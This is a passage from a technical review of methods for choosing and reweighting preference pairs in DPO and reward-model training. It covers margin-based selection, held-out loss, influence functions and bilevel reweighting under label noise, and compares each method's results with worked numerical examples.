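| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

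The selected pairs beat a random subset of the same size by 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on a win rate near 20% is roughly 1.4 points. None of the four gains is convincing on its own, but all are positive. On Skywork, the random 10% beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, so more than half of the selected pairs' gain over the full dataset came from training on less data.

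The advantage over random selection was larger for reward models. Qi and colleagues trained these from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs. The lowest-margin subsets beat random ones by 1.3 to 4.0 points on the four datasets, but training on the full data scored higher on all except SHP. On Skywork, the lowest-margin subset reached 77.9% accuracy on difficult chat pairs, compared with 68.9% for the full data. Its accuracy on reasoning was only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full data and 63.4% for the random subset.

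### Why a signed ranking puts contradicted pairs first

Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the factor σ(−m), which scales a pair's DPO update. The factor rises towards 1 as the margin m becomes more negative, as they note, but they also write that it reaches its maximum of one half at m = 0, so pairs near zero give the strongest training signal. That claim holds only if no margins are negative, which they assume is true of well-aligned data.

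The procedure sorts pairs by the signed margin, not its absolute value, so it first selects those with the most negative margins. In these contradicted pairs, the model favours the response marked as rejected. They can be common, since Xu and colleagues found that even a model trained with DPO misranks many correctly labelled pairs. If the selecting model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, the lowest 10% contains only contradicted pairs and none of the near-ties that the argument describes.

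A second argument in the paper has the same problem. Qi and colleagues point out that the entropy of the predicted preference, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is highest at a margin of zero. But a signed ranking selects a pair with a margin of −3, where the entropy is only 0.28 bits, before a pair with a margin of zero, where it is 1 bit.

The gradient argument is also about the model in training, whereas the margins come from the model that selected the pairs. The new policy starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so the selected pairs don't get larger updates at first. They get larger updates later only if the policy develops margins similar to the selecting model's.

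One set of results suggests that the pairs with the lowest margins may be poor training data. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of pairs scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.1% for one trained on all pairs. Training on the lowest 10% gave 70.6%, and the lowest 15% gave 71.1%. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the low score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. A concentration of wrong labels among the most negative margins would produce this pattern.

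Length plays a smaller part. Long responses tend to have larger margins, both positive and negative, and the pairs selected from Skywork were about 7% longer than average. Selecting the longest 10% of pairs gave about a quarter of the improvement over random selection that selecting by margin gave. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length made the selection worse.

### Dropping pairs with a high held-out loss

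Gao and colleagues began by studying the order in which models learn preference pairs. They defined a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4, and measured it only on pairs outside the training data. They tracked 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten samples of training data for each. The order was similar across runs, and a pair that one model learned late was usually learned late by the others.

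Measuring the learned step requires a test after every update. As a cheaper substitute, Gao and colleagues use the validation loss, which is the DPO loss −log σ(m) on a pair that the scoring model never trained on. Its average for each pair had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step. Their method, Selective DPO, has three stages:

1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train a copy of the starting model on each half with DPO. Do this for three different splits, which gives six models. (The paper calls them reference models, but they are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.)
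2. Score each pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the three losses.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses, 50% in the case of UltraFeedback, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them, from the lowest loss to the highest.

Six runs on half the data take as much compute as three full runs, so the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times the training compute of ordinary DPO.

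The validation loss contains the same information as the signed margin. It is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.69 at 0 and 1.31 at −1, so for any one model, ranking pairs by loss reverses the ranking by margin. Averaging over three models changes this only slightly. Qi and colleagues therefore keep the end of the ranking that Gao and colleagues discard, although the two groups use different models to compute the margin.

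Gao and colleagues report that their method raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, because the method tends to produce longer responses, which the paper lists as a limitation. The DPO baselines also came from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may reflect the training set-up. But the team's own runs on UltraFeedback with four models also support the method, since training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

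Selecting pairs this way lowered accuracy in mathematics. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the discarded pairs involve mathematics, and that the model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Accuracy also fell by 6 points for Llama, but by less than 3 for Qwen and Gemma.

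### Too hard, or wrongly labelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that the discarded pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their main evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, trained on a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs in order of increasing loss. They fitted a curve to the results of ten runs per size and took its peak as the best share of the data, which was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

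Wrong labels alone could also make the best share rise with model size, even though the dataset contains the same number of them for every model. Each size of model produced its own ranking, and a stronger model should be better at placing correctly labelled pairs above wrongly labelled ones, which would push the harmful pairs closer to the end.

To test for wrong labels, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs for Mistral-7B. Performance still declined, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But reversing all of these labels would help only if most of them were wrong, so the test can't rule out a smaller share of wrong labels. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversal would leave 70% wrong. A more selective correction on UltraFeedback gives stronger evidence for their conclusion. Reversing only the labels that a separate reward model contradicted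 raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4%, while Selective DPO reached 27.1%.

The paper's examples suggest a mixture of causes. Around the 60th percentile of loss, the labels are correct but the tasks need particular skills, such as adding two very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three examples at the very top of the loss range to be mislabelled. In one of these, the answer labelled as better is a gushing, childlike reply about World Cup tickets, and the other is a plain, correct "Yes." In the three pairs with the lowest losses, the rejected answer is in that same childlike style. A high held-out loss can therefore mean that a pair conflicts with the rest of the dataset, even if it isn't difficult.

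### Negative margins and near-zero margins

Neither paper separates contradicted pairs from near-ties, but Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did in *Less is More*. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and used it to compute implicit margins for the whole dataset. After removing extreme outliers, they trained new policies on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the margin ranking. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

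| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero were somewhat worse than random ones, but those with the most negative margins were far worse on all three datasets. This is the most direct evidence against the way Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin.

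It also complicates Gao and colleagues' explanation. When Deng and colleagues trained on only the most negative pairs, the training loss fell as quickly as on the most positive ones. It stayed high only for pairs with margins near zero. The most negative pairs were evidently not too difficult for a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned them easily and became worse as a result.

A high implicit margin doesn't guarantee quality either. On TL;DR, the pairs with the most positive implicit margins did much worse than random pairs, while selecting by a reward model's explicit margin gave 66.3%. On HH, the implicit margin worked, but selecting by the explicit margin gave 82.3%, slightly below random selection. The two margins were only weakly correlated.

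### Combining implicit and explicit margins

Deng and colleagues therefore turn each margin into a rough probability that the label is correct, then combine the probabilities. For a margin m_i from source i,

p_i = (clip(m_i, L, U) − L) / (U − L),

where clip replaces values below L with L and values above U with U. They set L to −2 and choose U for each source so that only a few outliers exceed it. The implicit margin here leaves out β. The combined score for two sources is

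P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)],

which is Bayes' rule for two sources that make independent errors, with no prior reason to favour either response.

Suppose U is 6 for both sources. If both margins are 4, each gives a probability of 0.75, and the combined score is 0.90. Margins of 5 and −1 give probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, which combine to 0.50. A margin of −2 or lower from one source reduces the score to zero unless the other source's margin has reached its upper limit. With these settings, a margin of zero gives a probability of 0.25, which counts against the pair, and two zero margins give a score of 0.10. The method therefore ranks both near-ties and contradicted pairs low.

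Deng and colleagues give a theoretical argument for preferring large margins, based on the fact that label noise shrinks the reward differences a model learns. For example, a true reward gap of 2 means the better response wins 88% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, it wins 73% of the time, the rate expected from a gap of 1. Selecting pairs with large margins raises the estimate again.

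On TL;DR, the combined score raised the win rate to 83.3%, well above either margin alone. The benefit was smaller in four experiments with Llama-3-8B models, each trained on 6,000 pairs, which is 10% of either UltraFeedback or a version of it with new responses. In these experiments, the combined score beat the better single margin by 0.2 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate, and beat training on all the pairs by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to know in advance which margin will fail.

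### Alignment potential

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract the policy's current implicit margin from the explicit margin. The difference measures how much the policy still has to learn from the pair, because in the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, the policy's implicit margin equals the explicit margin on every pair.

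This simple difference is highest for pairs where the reward model and the policy disagree most, including those where the reward model is wrong. In one example, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers were called and requires "No answer" if the passage doesn't say. The passage doesn't say, but the reward model scores an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one. The policy favors the correct answer, so its margin is −5.5. The difference is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, which would make this mislabelled pair look extremely valuable.

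Huang and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values. Their alignment potential score is

M_AP = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

The example now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels among the top 10% of pairs when the score used absolute values.

The absolute value discards the direction of the policy's preference. A pair with margins of 6.2 and +5.5, which the policy has almost finished learning, also scores 0.7. A correctly labelled pair that the policy gets badly wrong receives the same score, even though the policy may learn the most from it. The formula suits data in which a strong contradiction usually means a labelling error.

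The implicit margin is proportional to β, so the balance between the two margins depends on β. As β approaches 0, the implicit margin vanishes and the pairs with the largest explicit margins rank highest. As β goes to infinity, the implicit margin dominates and the pairs with the smallest absolute implicit margins rank highest. For example, suppose one pair has an explicit margin of 6 and a log-ratio difference of 20, and another has 2 and 5. At β = 0.1 their scores are 4.0 and 1.5, so the first pair ranks higher. At β = 1 their scores are −14 and −3, so the second pair ranks higher.

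DPO's margins all start at zero, so in practice Huang and colleagues use the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. This reward is β times a response's average log-probability per token. They also rescale both margins and tune the balance between them. The score they test therefore penalizes pairs in which the starting model already assigns one response a much higher probability than the other. Training on the best-scoring 40% of pairs, about 24,000, gave their two models length-controlled win rates 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than training on a random 40%.

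*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gap in average log-probability but keeps the pairs where it is large. Llama-3-8B trained on 31% of UltraFeedback scored 7.80 out of 10 on the benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 7.40 when trained on the full dataset. For Mistral-7B, keeping 48% made almost no difference. Pairs with large gaps also tended to have large differences in GPT-4's ratings, whichever response had the higher average log-probability. The gap may therefore have been a proxy for the explicit margin, which Huang and colleagues already include. This can't fully explain why the two papers favor opposite gaps, because Huang and colleagues also found that selecting for small gaps alone worked better than random selection.

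### Choosing pairs before labelling them

The case for favouring small-margin pairs is stronger when nobody has labelled the pairs yet. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, asked which pairs are worth paying annotators to compare. They first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 labelled pairs, then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. Their method selects only one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt for labelling. A reward model stood in for the human annotators.

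Choosing the pair with the smallest margin gave better policies than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest margin gave worse ones. The ranking was the same when Yang and colleagues took one random pair per prompt and selected among prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to a training set of 15,000 helped, but adding the 5,000 with the largest margins hurt.

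Before a pair is labelled, only the size of its margin is available, because there is no label for the sign to agree or disagree with. Selecting small margins therefore picks pairs that the policy ranks as nearly tied. In a dataset that already has labels, selecting the lowest signed margins would instead start with the pairs whose labels the policy contradicts, so the result doesn't support that method.

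Yang and colleagues suggest that labels on uncertain pairs are more informative, and that training on large-margin pairs makes the policy overfit to its existing preferences. Overfitting may matter more, because the policy was on average nearly as uncertain about the large-margin pairs as about the small-margin ones. Its ranking matched the new labels on 61% to 63% of large-margin pairs and 54% to 55% of small-margin pairs.

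### Can the results be reconciled?

The methods differ in more than the end of the ranking they keep.

| Method | Model behind the implicit score | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A separate model with preference training from elsewhere | Lowest 10% by signed margin |
| Gao and colleagues | Six copies of the policy, each trained on half the dataset | Lowest 50% by held-out loss on UltraFeedback |
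| Deng and colleagues | A small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset | Highest 10% by combined score in the main tests |
| Huang and colleagues | The starting model | Highest 40% by alignment potential |
| Diwan and colleagues | The starting model | Largest absolute gaps, 21% to 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | The current policy | Smallest absolute margins, before labelling |

The selecting model and the noise rate are the most promising explanations, and they interact. Suppose that a share q of the labels is wrong, and that the selecting model identifies the better response with probability a, independently of the labelling errors. The share of contradicted pairs with a wrong label is then

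qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)].

| | 5% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting model 70% accurate | 11% | 37% |
| Selecting model 90% accurate | 32% | 69% |

When the data is clean and the selecting model is mediocre, most of the pairs it contradicts have correct labels and could be worth learning, but when the data is noisy and the model is good, most of them are mislabeled. The lowest-margin pairs therefore become less suitable for training as the selecting model improves.

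The meaning of a negative margin also depends on where the selecting model got its preferences. Gao's and Deng's teams trained theirs on part of the dataset they were filtering, so a negative margin meant that a pair conflicted with the dataset's usual preferences. Qi's team used a model trained by outside developers, so a negative margin could instead mean that the model lacked a preference common in the new dataset. Qi's team found similar results with two other selecting models, but outside developers had trained those as well.

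Model size explains less of the disagreement. It may affect how many hard pairs a policy can use, as Gao and colleagues found, but their recommendation is the opposite of Qi and colleagues', and both groups trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

The share of pairs kept matters when comparing the two papers. Qi and colleagues report beating a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they limited that baseline to 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and lowers performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which differs from the held-out-loss procedure. A small share doesn't always require hard pairs, though. Deng and colleagues used only 10% of UltraFeedback, taken from the high-margin end, and outperformed training on the full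 dataset.

The results on UltraFeedback remain the hardest to reconcile. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on the lowest-margin pairs beat training on random ones by 0.9 points, but in Deng and colleagues' experiment, training on the most negative pairs scored 46 points below random. The two experiments used different policies, selecting models, subset sizes and opponents in the win-rate test. Running both selecting models on the same data, with the same policy and number of pairs, would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of selecting model. For a dataset that already has labels, the evidence favours treating strongly negative margins as a warning and checking a sample of those pairs before training on them.

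## Scoring a pair by its effect on held-out preferences

A margin shows whether a model's ranking of a pair matches the label, but not whether training on the pair would improve the model. The direct test is to train the policy once with the pair and once without it, then compare the two policies' losses on a validation set of preference pairs kept out of training. The difference is the pair's leave-one-out value. Computing it for every pair in a dataset of 60,000 would take 60,001 training runs, and chance variation between runs would probably be larger than the effect of most single pairs.

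### From leave-one-out value to a dot product

Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, estimate this value from gradients without retraining. Suppose the policy takes one small step on pair d with learning rate η. Its parameters change by −η∇ℓ(d), where ℓ(d) is the pair's loss, so the validation loss L_val changes by about

−η ∇L_val · ∇ℓ(d).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step lowers the validation loss.

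The full influence function describes how the fully trained parameters would change if the pair's weight rose slightly. This adds the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss:

I(d) = ∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries. Many researchers therefore replace it with the identity matrix, which brings back the simple dot product. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this for DPO. Writing g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, they get

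I(d) = β σ(−m) × v · (g_w − g_l), with v = (β/n) Σ σ(−m_i)(g_w,i − g_l,i).

The vector v is the average direction in which the n validation pairs push the policy. The score therefore multiplies the size of DPO's usual update by how much that update agrees with the validation set.

For example, a policy might have only two parameters, where raising the first makes its answers more accurate and raising the second makes them longer. Two validation pairs have margins of 0 and directions g_w − g_l of (3, 1) and (1, 1). If we leave out β, v is 0.5 times the average direction, (2, 1), which gives (1, 0.5).

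| Training pair | Direction | Margin | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, not yet learned | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 |
| Correct label, already learned | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.047 × 2.5 = 0.12 |
| Correct label, policy disagrees | (2, 1) | −2 | 0.88 × 2.5 = 2.20 |
| Flipped label, policy disagrees | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0.88 × −2.5 = −2.20 |
| Unrelated to the validation pairs | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
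| Accurate short answer preferred | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The third and fourth pairs have the same margin but opposite influence signs, because the validation pairs provide outside evidence about which direction is right.

Dropping the Hessian can change whether a pair appears helpful or harmful. If the training loss curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first part of the product by four. The last pair's influence is then 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.125, which makes it look mildly harmful, although it looked mildly helpful when the Hessian was left out.

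### Finding mislabelled pairs

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models, keeping an approximate inverse Hessian. To make this practical, they compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving dot products. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

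In the first experiment, 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH's helpfulness data were flipped to favour longer responses. The gradients came from a Llama-3-8B reward model trained on these pairs, and the validation pairs all had helpful, concise chosen responses. A flipped pair ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for detectors based on the reward model's uncertainty or on distance from the validation data. When the flipped labels favoured flattery instead, the flipped pair ranked as more harmful 71% of the time.

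Min and colleagues also scored the original data, without planted errors, and asked people to check the 100 pairs scored as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100. Influence scores were therefore useful for finding pairs to inspect, but automatically reversing all 100 labels would have introduced 38 errors while fixing 47.

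### Why the middle third trained best

Zhang and colleagues found that high influence does not mark the best pairs, even if low influence marks bad ones. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they computed each training pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs, divided the training pairs into thirds by influence, and continued DPO on each third separately. They used another 300 pairs for testing.

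Training on the low-influence third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. Training on the high-influence third lowered the loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing.

A test loss that rises along with the average margin is a sign of overfitting. Suppose two test pairs both have margins of 1, so the average loss is 0.31. If further training moves the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. The policy now ranks the second pair incorrectly, and its added confidence about the first lowers the loss too little to make up for that.

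Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper cut-off. They argue that the validation labels are imperfect, so v points partly in the wrong direction. The resulting error in a pair's score grows with the size of the pair's gradient, so pairs with large gradients can get very high or very low scores by mistake.

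This argument explains why extreme scores are unreliable, but it doesn't show that pairs with middling scores are better. As long as noisy scores still rise with the true ones, the top third should contain better pairs on average. Another possible cause is that influence estimates the effect of a single small step. Pairs at the top have large gradients that point roughly along v, and training only on them may move the policy well outside the region where the estimate holds. The middle third also includes pairs the policy has already learned, whose influence is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues count these as good data.

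### Two cheaper scores

Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no gradients.

The first, LossDiff, trains the current policy further on the validation set to get an auxiliary model. A pair's score is its loss under the current policy minus its loss under the auxiliary model. If the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is 0.30, and the pair evidently contains something that can also be learned from the validation set. If the auxiliary model is one small gradient step from the current policy, the score is approximately the learning rate times the pair's influence. In practice the auxiliary model is trained for much longer than one step, so the score matches influence less closely.

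The second is the implicit margin (Zhang and colleagues' IRM), which needs no validation set. The correlation with influence reached 0.77 for LossDiff on the Qwen model and 0.67 for the margin on the Llama model, but the latter then fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. By then the policy had probably memorised much of its training data, including wrong labels, so a high margin no longer indicated a correct label.

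The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range of both scores:

1. Train the policy on the training pairs for a short time, such as one epoch.
2. Continue training a copy on the validation set to get the auxiliary model.
3. Score every training pair with both models and discard the pairs that are extreme on either score.
4. Retrain the policy on the remaining pairs.

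Scoring the 5,000 pairs took about 5 minutes instead of 10 hours, not counting the time to train the auxiliary model. After the first epoch, the rule's selection overlapped with that of truncated influence by 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either score alone. The improvement is moderate, because two random selections that each keep 60% of the pairs would overlap by 0.60 on this measure. The approximation does not seem to have made the trained model worse. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM won 86.1% of comparisons against its starting model, compared with 85.4% when the pairs were selected by truncated influence.

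Zhang and colleagues held out 20% of UltraFeedback as the validation set and tested five models with DPO and with SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss. They report that training on 50% to 64% of the data improved the win rate by an average of 13.58% over training on all the training pairs. This is a relative gain, and the absolute gain calculated from their individual results averages about 9 percentage points (10 for DPO and 8 for SLiC).

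Adding the validation pairs to the ordinary training set brought no consistent benefit, so the extra data doesn't explain the gain. LossDiff-IRM's advantage over a stronger competitor, the alignment potential score of Huang and colleagues, varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, LossDiff-IRM averaged 86.6% over four benchmarks and the alignment potential score averaged 80.2%. On Qwen3-8B the two were almost level, at 68.7% and 68.1%.

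LossDiff accounted for most of the improvement on the larger Llama. Selecting by LossDiff alone raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 77.6% to 82.4%, while selecting by the margin alone lowered it to 76.9%. A Llama policy trained only on the discarded pairs still beat its starting model 64% of the time.

### Whether quality depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of preference data depends partly on the model being trained, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. The influence formula allows this because its gradients and margin are computed from the policy. Their experiments support the conclusion less directly, by showing that the sets LossDiff-IRM selected for different Pythia models overlapped more than the sets it selected for models from different families. Some of that difference could be noise, because the comparison has no baseline for how much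 the selections differ between two training runs of the same model.

Selecting pairs by GPT-4's rating gap offers a better clue, because it picks the same pairs for every model. On the 80-question Vicuna-Bench, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. On the much larger AlpacaEval, Llama gained 2.7 points and Qwen stayed the same. A subset can therefore suit one model better than another, but no experiment here tested whether a single pair helped one model and harmed another.

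Other evidence suggests that much of a pair's quality is shared across models, since the models Gao and colleagues studied for Selective DPO learned pairs in much the same order. Both findings make sense if some defects, such as a flipped label, affect all models, while others depend on what a particular policy has already learned.

### Learning the weights

Instead of scoring pairs first and choosing a cut-off later, a developer can learn the weights during training. This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimization problem:

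choose w to minimize L_val(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimizes Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ).

An inner loop trains the policy θ on the weighted pairs. An outer loop adjusts the weights w to improve the resulting policy on a second objective, usually the loss on clean validation data. DORM applies the same idea to the training data of reward models.

The simplest version appears outside preference learning, in a test called data hyper-cleaning. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (2025) uses 2,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, and gives each image its own weight between 0 and 1. The outer loop tunes these weights to lower the loss on 2,000 correctly labelled images. The mislabelled images should then end up with weights near zero.

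Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the weights is far too slow for a language model. Most methods look only one training step ahead. If N pairs share a step with learning rate α, raising the weight of pair i changes the outer loss at a rate of

−(α/N) ∇L_val · ∇ℓ_i.

This is the influence score with the validation gradient computed after the step. The outer loop raises the weights of pairs with positive influence and lowers the weights of pairs with negative influence.

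Scoring data by its effect after one training step can lead to the wrong weights. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More: Convergence Benefits of Fewer Data Weight Updates over Longer Horizon*, studied weights on whole training domains and gave an example with a single parameter θ. The first domain's loss and the validation loss are both θ²/2, and the second domain's loss is (θ − 1)²/2, so the first domain should get all the weight. But at θ = −10 the two domains' gradients are −10 and −11, and their products with the validation gradient are 100 and 110, so the one-step score is higher for the second domain. Das and colleagues prove that from a distant enough start, looking one step ahead drives the first domain's weight to 0. Looking further ahead before each weight update fixes the problem. Their general results assume strongly convex losses, which language models don't have,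 but the example has no noisy data, so the error comes from the method.

### Consistency in place of clean labels

Clean validation preferences are expensive to collect. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, introduced PACMR-DPO, which does without them. They start by asking what weights would undo label noise. If annotators truly prefer A with probability p but the noisy data record A as chosen with probability q, the best ratio between the weights of the labels "A chosen" and "B chosen" is

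[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)].

Suppose p is 0.90 and 20% of labels flip at random. Then q is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, and plain DPO trains toward a margin of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of the correct log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Giving the "A chosen" labels 3.2 times the weight of the others restores the correct margin. Qu and colleagues prove that two-level optimization finds such weights under ideal conditions. These include knowing the clean preferences in the outer loop, so the proof doesn't cover the method they use in practice.

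That method computes each weight as w = σ(am + b). A small neural network supplies a and b from the pair's implicit margin m and the sum of its two implicit rewards. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take one trial step on a batch of weighted pairs.
2. For a second batch, record which response the updated policy prefers, ignoring the dataset's label. Keep only the pairs where the policy's confidence is at least 60%.
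3. Translate those prompts from English to Chinese and back, leaving the responses unchanged.
4. Adjust the weight network so that the policy prefers the same responses with the reworded prompts.
5. Recompute the weights and take the real training step.

The weight network needs the dot product of each training pair's gradient with the outer gradient. To avoid calculating a separate gradient for every pair, Qu and colleagues move the policy's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the outer gradient and measure how each pair's loss changes, which takes two extra forward passes. They also update the weight network only once every 10 policy steps.

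They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5.1 judged each method's answers to 800 prompts against those of plain DPO. The table gives the share of outright wins. Because ties were common, a share below 50% can still be an improvement. At 40% noise on HH, for example, PACMR-DPO won 41% of comparisons and lost about 17%.

| Method | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 30% | TL;DR 40% | HH 20% | HH 30% | HH 40% |
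|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, a noise-tolerant variant | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Learned weights, clean validation data | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

Each figure has a sampling error of a little under 2 points. Learning the weights clearly beat the fixed formula in three of the six settings, by 7 to 12 points, and made little difference in the others. PACMR-DPO did about as well as, or better than, the version with clean validation data. But that version had only 256 validation pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH, and Qu and colleagues suggest that such small sets may not represent the full range of preferences.

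The learned weights show how much noise the method removed. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, so the flipped pairs' share of the total weight fell from 20% to about 10%. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, and the flipped pairs' share fell only from 40% to 39%.

### When the validation set or the consistency signal is biased

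Random label errors in the validation set do limited damage. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of its labels, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 84.0% to 79.0%, still above the 77.6% from training on all pairs. At a margin of zero, flipping a validation pair's label exactly reverses its contribution to v. Flipping 40% of the labels therefore shrinks v to about a fifth of its length but leaves its average direction unchanged, so the ranking of the training pairs stays mostly the same.

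Systematic errors in the validation labels change the direction of v. In the two-parameter example, suppose the labels mainly reward length, so that v is (0.2, 1) instead of (1, 0.5). The score of the pair whose preferred answer is short and accurate drops from 0.25 to −0.40, while the score of the pair with direction (−1, 2), which makes answers longer and less accurate, rises from 0 to 0.90. Selecting by score would then discard the first pair and keep the second for training. A larger validation set with the same bias would only make the wrong ranking more precise. Zhang and colleagues took both their training and validation pairs from UltraFeedback, so their method would have treated any bias shared by all of GPT-4's ratings as quality.

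Min and colleagues found that the choice of validation set matters. They detected length bias better with a validation set of concise responses than with a verbose or unfiltered set. When they took validation pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the detection score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, where 0.50 is chance.

PACMR-DPO avoids biased validation labels by not using any, but its consistency signal can reinforce the policy's existing preferences. A policy that always prefers the longer response will do so before and after the prompt is translated, because the responses don't change. The outer loop then favors weights that strengthen the preference for longer responses. These experiments can't reveal this failure because their only noise is random label flips, which don't consistently favor one kind of response.

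Qu and colleagues' own check suggests that consistent mistakes are common. They used a policy trained without added flips and looked at the pairs on which it was at least 60% confident. On HH, the policy's preference stayed the same after translation for 97% of these pairs but matched the dataset's label for only 76%, so at least 21% passed the consistency test while contradicting the label. Some of those labels may be wrong, since Min and colleagues' checkers found 13 errors in 100 random pairs, but probably not all of them are.

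A small, carefully chosen validation set can reveal a bias that consistency can't. Min and colleagues still detected length bias with only 50 validation pairs, few enough for experts to check by hand.

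## Changing the weights as training proceeds

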